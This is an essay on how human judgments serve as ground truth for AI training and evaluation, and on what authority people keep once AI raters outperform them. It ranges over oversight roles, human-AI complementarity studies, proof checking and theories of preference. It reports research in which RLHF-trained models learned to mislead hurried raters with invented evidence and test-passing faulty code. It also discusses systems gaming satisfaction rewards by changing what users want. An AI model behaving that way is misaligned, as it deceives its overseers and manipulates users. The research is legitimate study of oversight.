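# What authority people keep once AI evaluates better than they do

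## How people came to serve as ground truth, and what it means to lose that role

Developers of AI systems have long trained and tested them against human judgments. A person writes the answer the system should have given, picks the better of two answers, or marks an output right or wrong, and the developers score the system by how closely it agrees. The human judgment serves as the *ground truth*, which means that developers score other answers against it even if it is wrong. This made sense while people were the better judges. AI now judges better than people do on a growing number of tasks, and developers who can use it have less reason to pay for human judgments. Deciding what people should still do, and with what authority, is partly a question of engineering and partly one of law and political philosophy.

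### How human judgments enter an AI system

A language model is first trained to predict text from a huge body of writing. This gives it knowledge and skill but no settled way of behaving toward a user, so developers teach it one in post-training. The simplest way is through demonstrations, in which people write good replies to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. But demonstrations are slow to write, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced.

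Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits that difference. The model produces two replies to the same request, and a *human rater*, meaning a person who judges AI outputs for training or testing, picks the better one. From many such preference labels the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

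P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes a great many new replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No person needs to read the new replies. The quantities are still large: Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, put the human input to Meta's Llama 2 chat models at nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference labels.

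People also supply test labels, the answer keys and ratings that developers use to measure a finished system. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, people also write a list of principles, and an *AI rater* (an AI system that judges the outputs of AI systems, also called an AI judge) picks whichever of two replies fits them better. Developers then train the reward model on these picks rather than on human preference labels, so people write the rules but no longer judge individual cases.

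### What automatic checks and AI raters took over

By 2026 developers had two main ways to produce a reward without asking a person to judge each reply. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, it compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. For open-ended work, developers use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a method in which a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, an AI rater assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into one number. AI raters have become common in testing as well as training, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) calls them the dominant method of evaluation.

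In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sort these methods into five levels by what people must keep supplying while the model learns. At L0 every training example needs its own human answer or judgment. At L1 people put their standards into something reusable, such as a reward model or a rubric. At L2 the reward comes mainly from the model's own confidence, agreement among several of its answers, a stored reference text, or the result of running a program. At L3 machines also generate the tasks, and at L4 tasks, rewards and model develop together while people set the aims and safety limits and audit from outside. RLHF falls partly in L0 and partly in L1. A mathematics problem with an answer key written by a person belongs at L0, even if a program does the marking, because each new problem needs a new key. The levels do not measure how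 reliable the result is, and Yang and colleagues warn that rewards with less independent evidence behind them are more open to shared errors and to exploitation by the model in training.

So the work has changed more than it has disappeared. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows Katya, a writer who lost content work to AI and then took a job through Mercor, which sells training data. She and several hundred others invented requests that users might make, wrote ideal replies, and then listed in detail what made each reply ideal. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The July 2026 system card for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, but it still lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

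### When a person stops being a useful trainer

A person is still a useful trainer for a task if adding one more of their labels to a system's training data, then retraining, can be expected to improve the system. They stop being useful when the extra label makes no difference or makes the system worse. It can make the system worse because a model learns whatever the labels reward. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point to models that copy human mistakes and models that produce false claims which people rate highly.

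Wen and colleagues built a direct test of this. Their method has a pretrained model label its own training data. It starts from a handful of random labels, often eight. It then takes one example at a time, gives it the label the model finds most probable in light of all the other labels, and repairs any contradictions (two different answers to one sum cannot both be right). The score it tries to raise is

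U = α · (how well each label can be predicted from the rest) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two. A labelling that raises U stays. One that lowers it usually goes, though early in the search the method keeps some of these so as not to get stuck. No person says at any point which answers are correct.

A model trained on its own labels reached 68.0% accuracy on Alpaca, a set of paired replies that people compare for helpfulness and harmlessness, while one trained on ordinary human labels reached 65.5%. Wen and colleagues then trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One used a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, and the other used no human labels. The two performed equally well on average, but the unsupervised assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect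 the human labels were of higher quality.

That is good evidence that human labels can become unnecessary as training data. It is weaker evidence that people have become unnecessary as a standard. A single person's label was the worse training data, but the "correct" answers in the Alpaca test were still majority votes of four human labels.

A person who scores lower than the AI can still be useful. Equally accurate labels can train models of different quality. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as the model's own, the corrupted set trained a worse model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports something similar for models that score reasoning step by step. A model trained without human labels could lag at locating errors and still work about as well as a source of reward. People who are worse than the AI on average may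 also be better on particular cases. In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences and individual people on 75.1%. Giving the AI's least confident cases to people and taking their majority vote raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Good judgment can be useful even when there is too little of it to apply to every example. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a model against a cheap AI rater and periodically corrected that rater with written feedback from an expert. Without the corrections, quality as judged by the expert rose and then fell within a few hundred training steps. With them, Claude Haiku 4.5, writing plans for research experiments, got the full benefit of expert supervision from a tenth of the expert's judgments.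 The "expert" was a stronger AI standing in for a person, so the experiment shows that a little good judgment can help a lot, but not whether that judgment has to be human.

### A disability agency, and two senses of ground truth

Suppose, as a running example, that a public agency pays a disability benefit. A claimant qualifies if she has a medical condition that keeps her from working, her income is below a limit, and refusal would cause her hardship. Officials used to decide claims. Now an AI system reads the medical file, the payroll records and the claimant's statement, and proposes a decision with reasons. Suppose also that specialists reopened 1,000 old claims and took their time over each. The AI had reached the same answer as the specialists in 930 of them, and the officials had in 850.

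Some of the questions in a claim are factual, such as what the claimant earned last year or whether she has multiple sclerosis. These questions have answers whether or not an official has recorded them, and an official's finding is evidence, good or bad, of what the answer is. People serve as ground truth here only because their findings are evidence, so a better source of evidence can replace them.

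Other questions have no answer to discover in that way. Suppose a tenant can pay her rent if she sells the car she uses to visit her mother. The statute doesn't define whether that is hardship, and no measurement can settle it, so somebody with the authority to do so has to decide what the word covers. Preference is the clearest case. If a man honestly says which of two poems he likes better, an expert can't correct him from the outside. People are the ground truth here by definition, and Jain and colleagues likewise describe human preferences as a region where people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI.

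Many questions mix fact and value. Whether someone in pain is able to work, for example, depends on how much pain they are in and on how much pain a person should have to work through.

Wen and colleagues imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the one containing the word "sun" always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. Their method had matched human supervision on other tasks, but here it did no better than chance, as they had expected. Nothing the model knew about poetry could reveal this person's taste, so somebody had to ask. An AI may predict a person's tastes very well once it has seen enough of their choices, but the person still determines whether those predictions are right.

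An AI system's confidence may not show whether a question is a matter of fact. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with liberal and conservative political claims, and had a model (Llama 3.1 70B) score all of them for truth, using methods that need no human labels on the task. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics solutions and middling scores to the political claims. On a measure where 50% means equal confidence about both, none of the methods reached 60%, including some that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and the model is old. Still, the result gives the agency a reason not to rely on the system's own confidence to decide which parts of a claim are matters of fact.

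It also casts doubt on the 930 and the 850. Those figures count correct answers for income and diagnosis, but for hardship they count agreement with a group of specialists. A claimant might dispute whether these specialists should have the last word on hardship.

### Accuracy and authority

*Accuracy* concerns who is right more often, and *authority* concerns whose answer settles the matter. They are easy to confuse because the same person often has both. But a patient has the authority to refuse an operation even when her surgeon, who knows more, correctly believes it would help her.

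The argument that AI should decide because it is more accurate assumes that whoever is more often right ought to settle the matter. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption for reading payroll records, but for defining hardship it is not even clear what it would mean. The disputed cases are in between. They are factual questions on which the AI is measurably better, but where a claimant may feel that a public body owes her a decision by someone who can answer for it. Whether a less accurate decision-maker can have a right to decide is an old problem about legitimate authority. The assumption has force because keeping authority with the worse judge means more errors. In the invented agency, it means about 80 more departures from the specialists' answer in every thousand claims, and where the question was one of fact, each is a mistake that affects somebody, perhaps through a refused benefit.

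A claim that people have authority also needs to specify which people. An official who decides what counts as hardship applies a standard on behalf of the public, whereas the reader of poems expresses a personal taste. The official does this even though the public never voted on the car.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A *human in the loop* must approve each decision before it takes effect, so at the agency no letter goes out until an official signs it. With a *human on the loop*, the letters go out by default, and an official watches and can step in. A *human over the loop* decides what the system is for, which rules it applies and whether it runs at all, but handles no individual claims. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) includes a European Union term for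 a similar role, "human-in-command", which makes people the ultimate authority over the system.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that being in the loop and being on the loop differ in kind rather than degree. In their scheme, the process cannot produce a decision without the person in the loop. The person on the loop stands outside a process that would finish without her, and she can prevent, modify or override the result. Even when she deliberately lets a decision pass, she contributes oversight, because she would have stopped a bad one. So a person in the loop who approves every decision can provide less oversight than a person on the loop who approves none but would step in if needed. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the scheme to an official who signs as a matter of routine. Under that scheme, the process needs her signature,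 but she provides no oversight.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. A person who is no longer useful as a trainer loses the last of these roles. That loss doesn't remove the need for someone to prevent accidents or authorise grave actions, though it may raise doubts about how well that person can do either.

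### Five roles that might remain

At the agency, then, the officials' decisions on old claims are no longer very useful as training data. People might still do five other things there.

- As the *authority on preferences*, people say what they want and value, including what is to count as hardship.
- As a *calibration anchor*, officials judge a small sample of claims with care, and the agency uses their answers to measure and correct the AI's judgments on all the rest.
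- A *tie-breaker* decides only the claims on which AI systems disagree or are unsure.
- A *veto holder* can stop a decision, such as the cancellation of a benefit, but does not choose what happens instead.
- As a *source of legitimacy*, people give the agency's decisions the standing that makes them binding even on claimants who think them wrong.

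## Where AI evaluators have overtaken people, and where they have not

To find out whether an AI judges better than people, researchers need a ground truth to score both against, such as the verdict of a panel of specialists or a bug whose location they already know. Where they have one, the AI is now often ahead, as it was in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, but its lead varies a lot from task to task. Whether a person who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on it by checking its work is a separate question. It matters more for oversight, because human reviewers will increasingly be less accurate than the AI as it improves.

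### Early warnings from 2024

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors made training examples by inserting bugs into the code and describing each one as if they had just found it, so the researchers knew what a good criticism had to mention. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training answers that human raters had marked as flawless. Adding a person still helped, because a contractor working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

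In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train models on the approval of people who miss mistakes. They trained models on reading questions and programming problems, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made people approve more answers without making the answers more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The models had learned to support wrong reading answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the few tests a hurried person would try.

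### More time, better help

Those raters had only minutes, so it was reasonable to hope that better conditions would fix the problem. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies of people checking a model they knew was usually, but not always, right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned the model about it, typically for several minutes, and could then change their answer. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model, asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four. People scored about 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answer every time.

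Half of them also read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This helped them when the model was wrong, but the difference in overall accuracy (73% against 69%) was not statistically significant. Recchia and colleagues then read the 72 conversations in which someone ended up right although the model had originally been wrong. In 20, the model gave the correct answer this time. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions will not help much against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

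The second study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, spread over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it on the web. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things worth looking up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Their research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues put this down to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A later group, whose members could earn $15 for each correct answer, showed the same pattern.

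Ten other people answered the questions with web search but no AI, and they also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored lower than nearly all of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer first does harm, but the result raises the question of how much the freelancers' checking helped.

These results conflict with an influential 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues went back to that data. On factual exam questions, people who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and people who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful cross-examination had produced the gains, one would expect the people who ended up right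 to have sent more messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

The number of messages is weak evidence by itself, since hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear on a reading task. But the explanation fits the first study, in which the researchers chose questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about, and the advantage over the model disappeared. If the explanation is right, the earlier gains depended on people knowing things the model did not. People have less of this extra knowledge as models improve, and all the models in these experiments are at least three years old.

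### What hundreds of experiments found

Recchia and colleagues covered four subjects. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked the same question of a much wider literature. They collected experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. They found 106 of these, with 370 comparisons among them. To put accuracy, errors and quality ratings on one scale they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

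g = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the combination did better by half the typical spread in scores.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than *whichever of the two was better alone* (g = −0.23). So there was no *complementarity* on average, meaning that people and AI together did not do better than either did alone. The combination did beat both where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding people made the result worse (g = −0.54).

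In more than 95% of these arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves over the AI. They illustrate this with a set of experiments that shared an interface and a pool of participants. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% again, and the two together 90%.

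If the pattern holds at the disability agency, where the AI agrees with the specialists more often than the officials do, letting officials revise every proposal would make the decisions less accurate than the AI's own. The revised decisions would probably still be more accurate than the ones officials made before they had the AI, so the agency might think the arrangement was working.

The experiments differed greatly, so their average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Most of the AI systems were also older ones that made predictions rather than held conversations. Recchia and colleagues note that the loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from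 2022 and 2023, so it might have been fading.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated an earlier meta-analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The AI alone beat people alone on decision tasks, and the two did about equally well on creative tasks. Arrangements that gave people and AI different parts of the job did better than the rest, although the researchers warn that this is a correlation and may have other causes.

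AI agents carried out this second review. They searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a "sanity check". A second AI from a different family checked many more, but they say that models from different families may still make similar errors.

People can help improve an AI's medical diagnoses without being better at diagnosis than the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out. The researchers pooled the diagnoses rather than showing a doctor the AI's answer and letting the doctor overrule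 it. Confirmation bias is much less likely to do damage when people give their answer before seeing the AI's.

### Mathematics, where a program checks the steps

People have given up more of the work of checking in mathematics than in any other field, but they have handed it to an ordinary program, Lean, rather than to an AI rater. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small core called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes is certain to establish its statement, even if nobody reads it. This is true whether the author is a careful mathematician or a language model that often makes things up.

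Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean used to be slow. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project, funded for several years, to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A machine finished first, in September 2026. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Buzzard is not depressed, because the machine took a somewhat different route and his team still has work to do.

New results now often come already checked. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten AI proofs with Lean certificates. One was on quantum parallel repetition, the problem of whether the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen mentions not having had time to look at the write-up, but presumes the proof is correct and notes that there is supposedly a version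 in Lean. A few years earlier, acceptance of the proof would have depended on experts like Yuen reading it.

### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, so someone who forgets this may write a claim quite different from the one they had in mind. If a theorem includes an assumption that can never hold, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept the proof.

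People therefore still read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, and every definition it relies on. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes this check for an important result in quantum complexity theory. Language models wrote all the Lean code. The project team and one of the original paper's authors then checked the main theorem and its definitions, down to Lean's basic building blocks, for weakened conclusions and assumptions that should not be there. SiliconANGLE (2026) made the same point about OpenAI's ten proofs, adding that a mathematician also has to judge whether each result matters.

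A correct statement can still be narrower than readers assume. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the proof shows that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. This establishes statements C and D of the Millennium Prize problem, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Whether this can happen without such a force is a separate question, and a newspaper reader would not learn of the difference from a Lean certificate.

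The most thorough human check so far concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The result was harder to check than most theorems because physicists had not agreed on how to express such theories in Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* notes that Lean's physics library had no definition of a quantum field theory. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, took on the check. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

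Douglas and colleagues found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

None of this shows that people are better than AI at noticing a weak formal statement. An AI could look for such weaknesses too, and once someone has written a stronger test, Lean can check whether the proof passes. But what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory" and how much credit an earlier paper deserves both depend partly on what physicists accept.

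The committee's work also led to a dispute about authority. Some people objected to its holding back OpenAI's material while checking it, an objection that did not depend on doubting the committee's expertise. Its members still think that a short delay is useful, but they concluded that the same group should not both set and apply the rules for delays. They want the physics community to decide, and until it does they are releasing everything immediately, marked as unassessed.

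An AI can explain a proof very well, but the explanation is no use to mathematicians until some of them understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 with this in mind. The STOC 2027 program committee (2026) argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

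The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, and by November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, so a video is imperfect evidence of understanding, but it at least requires a named person to explain the paper.

### Where AI raters are still unreliable

Most evaluation has no equivalent of Lean, and the AI raters that developers use instead make systematic errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes how raters' verdicts can change with the wording of the instructions or the order of the answers, and how raters both miss failures and report failures that aren't there. The error rates vary by task, so Shen and colleagues use a small set of human ratings to correct the AI ratings statistically.

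Finding subtle faults can be harder for a model than doing the work. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues, in which language models often failed to show that a slightly wrong program was wrong, even for problems they could solve from scratch. Newer models are much better programmers, but the study is a reason not to assume that a model that does a task well can also judge such work well.

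AI raters also struggle with vague categories, as do people. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had linguistics students label sentences from TED talks according to whether they expressed a feeling, judged someone's conduct or assessed the quality of a thing. Even after a semester of practice, the students did not reach high agreement. Language models came closer than the students to an experienced linguist's labels. After further training on the task, the best result was an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 would mean finding every instance of a category with no false alarms. But the standard was one linguist's reading of 440 sentences, and on a task this subjective some of the remaining disagreements may not be the model's mistakes.

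An AI rater's reliability also depends on how capable it is relative to the system it rates. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three language models translate 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, which few people can translate well. Other models then scored the translations for risk without seeing a human translation. When the raters were stronger models than the translators, reviewing the riskiest 10% of translations was enough to catch 81.6% of the major errors. That figure depends on the judgment of a panel of AI models, which decided what counted as a major error with a human translation to consult. Metzger also judged 500 items personally, and the risk scores were still the best of the warning signs when tested against those judgments.

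Raters from the same class as the translators were clearly worse, even though none of them scored its own work. A developer can avoid this problem for a small or old model by using a stronger model as the rater, but no stronger model is available to rate the strongest one.

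## People as the authority on their own preferences and values

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind call people "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. They expect AI to become good at predicting how it should behave in unfamiliar situations, but they doubt that it could work out what people want in completely new ones without asking them. Developers would have to keep asking because values change.

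People can be the authority on their own preferences even if others can predict what they will choose. No expert can overrule a woman who prefers tea to coffee, but a friend may know before she orders that she will choose tea, and an AI might learn to predict such choices for a great many people.

### An objection, and a narrower claim

When Bridgers, Jain and colleagues summarised the paper in a forum post, a commenter named Charlie objected that people's answers do not give direct access to some underlying truth. People answer differently in different contexts, and someone has to interpret their answers before acting on them. A person may even give an answer and then, when asked about it, disagree with it or say that she would trust some other process, perhaps an AI, more than herself. If people were always right about their own values, both her answer and what she later said about it would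 have to be right.

Bridgers, replying for the authors, agreed that people can be wrong about their own values, for instance when they are short of time or have poor incentives. Bridgers conceded that the word "accuracy" may mislead, and instead called people "definitionally the source of information about human values". If no human would endorse an AI's action, even under the best conditions for judging it, the action does not fit human values. Charlie accepted the new wording.

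Bridgers also described how this might work when people write a constitution for an AI. A carefully selected group would discuss a series of questions, and the AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it applied to particular situations. The group would then criticise the draft. The AI could push back on criticisms that contradicted what the group had said earlier, but people would decide whether the result was reasonable.

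The narrower claim is hard to deny, but it excludes only actions that nobody would accept, and among billions of people somebody will endorse almost anything. It also gives authority to the answer people would give under the best conditions, which may differ from the one they actually give. Philosophers and economists were debating that difference long before anyone proposed using AI to resolve it.

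### What a person would want if she knew more

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's actual preferences, which show in what she says and does, from her informed preferences. These are the ones she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, which he wrongly believes is the best treatment. B would do nothing for him, and the best treatment is medicine A. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A.

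If people's actual preferences determine what is good for them, they keep a great deal of authority, and an AI can only record their choices and help carry them out. Harsanyi thought that ethics and welfare economics should use informed preferences instead. People would then still supply the aims, but an AI that knows more medicine than a patient may know better than the patient which treatment he would want if informed. On this view, people can be wrong about their own preferences, at least where those depend on facts.

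Harsanyi thought that experts could not work out all of a person's informed preferences from the facts. Most patients with a painful terminal illness would presumably want to keep taking an addictive painkiller, but Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly. Harsanyi held that each patient's own considered judgment decides the matter, and a doctor could not learn that judgment just by knowing everything about the drugs.

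However, Harsanyi also refused to count some preferences as real, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day, or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. Whoever decides which preferences are real has a lot of power over other people. And nobody can observe an informed preference directly, as Harsanyi acknowledged. Suppose the disability agency's AI reports that a claimant, if fully informed, would rather go back to work than receive a benefit. If she denies this, the agency can reply that she has only told it her actual preference, not her informed one.

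A reasonable safeguard is to give people the information and ask them again. Ron will probably ask for A once he understands that B won't work. If he still refuses A, anyone who claims to know what he "really" wants should explain to him why they think so.

Some questions about what to value may have no answer that more information would reveal. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept this view but worries that it is circular, indeterminate and too passive. The indeterminacy matters most here, because if reading different books, or the same books in a different order, would give you different values, more information about you may not show which values to follow. Carlsmith concludes that you can't forever try to approximate the self you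 would become, and must at some point create yourself. You would still have to make that choice even after an AI had described where each option leads.

### Can other people, or an AI, know what is good for you?

Objective accounts of welfare leave people with less authority. Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) describes theories on which certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The good things might include knowledge and developing one's abilities, and the bad things being deceived or losing one's liberty. One argument for such theories uses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit supposes the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead. If the mathematics would make his life go better, even a fully informed preference can be wrong.

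On an objective list theory of well-being, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. What people say they want is then only evidence of what is good for them, and an AI might in principle have better evidence. People would still have to argue about what belongs on the list, and an AI might be good at that too. But if liberty is on the list, an AI that ran someone's life for her own good would take away one of the things that make her life go well.

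A third possibility is that welfare is happiness. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, a reply to Harsanyi, argues that anyone who accepts his move from actual to informed preferences should go further and treat welfare as happiness. One of its reasons is that adding up everyone's informed preferences double-counts welfare. If I want you to do well, your welfare is counted once for you and again for me. On this view, people can report how they feel but may be poor judges of what will make them happy.

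### If an AI can predict what you will enjoy

Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice*, lectures from 1986, asks why people value having a choice. In a restaurant, the obvious reason is that you are more likely to get food you enjoy if you order it yourself. Scanlon calls this the predictive value of choice, and it depends on the circumstances and the alternatives. You may choose less well if you are drunk or eager to impress your companions, and in an exotic restaurant you may do better to let a knowledgeable friend order.

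An AI that had seen what you and thousands of similar diners enjoyed might do better than the friend. Then the predictive reason for letting you order would be gone. If the AI ordered for you instead, whether it had chosen well would still depend on whether you enjoyed the meal.

Scanlon's other two reasons hold no matter who predicts better. A man wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would make a better choice, because the present then shows what he feels and knows about her. Scanlon calls this demonstrative value, and finds it even more important in decisions about where to work and how to live. Choice also has symbolic value. When people normally decide something for themselves, taking that decision away from someone implies that they are not competent to make it.

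If the agency's AI assigned claimants to retraining courses, and they ended up happier with these than with courses they would have picked, a claimant could accept this and still object that it is her career, and that people who aren't on benefits get to choose theirs. How much weight her objection deserves is a matter of judgment. Scanlon, for example, thinks people lose almost nothing when seat-belt laws take away a choice, but he knows that others disagree.

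Being satisfied with a choice later also doesn't show that it was the better one. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He stays at home and never regrets it, but he would never have regretted going to the party either. His solution is to compare how glad he would have been in each case, but he only lives through one of them. Similarly, the agency's AI might correctly predict that a claimant will be glad she trained as an electrician, even though she would have been much gladder as a nurse.

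### When the AI changes what people want

Satisfaction is an even worse guide if the AI can influence what people want. In another of Parfit's examples, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If a good life is one with the greatest total of satisfied desires, the injection makes your life better, because it gives you thousands of strong desires that will all be satisfied.

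Parfit finds this implausible. He proposes counting only a person's *global* preferences, which are about her life, or a part of it, as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without addiction.

A developer who rewards an AI system for satisfied users faces the same difficulty. The system can score well by giving people what they want or by changing what they want to match what it provides. Asking users about their lives as a whole would reveal some of these changes, because a person can enjoy every hour with a chatbot and still wish she spent fewer hours on it. But an AI could also change her global preferences. After years of daily conversation, she might sincerely approve of who she has become, and neither Harsanyi's test nor Parfit's would detect a problem.

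Recording what people want before they use a system would help, as would having someone other than its developer ask them. Neither measure is a complete answer. Teachers and friends also change what people want, often for the better, so somebody still has to decide which influences are acceptable.

### How well AI predicts preferences

These arguments matter more if AI predicts people's preferences well. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong AI raters agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, but notes that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise.

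Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, found less agreement between AI and people. They used a public dataset of about 55,000 comparisons in which people had read two chatbots' replies to a request and said which was better. Dropping ties, which made up more than a quarter of the total, left 39,716 comparisons. When given each request and its two replies, GPT-5.2 picked the reply people had preferred 68.34% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

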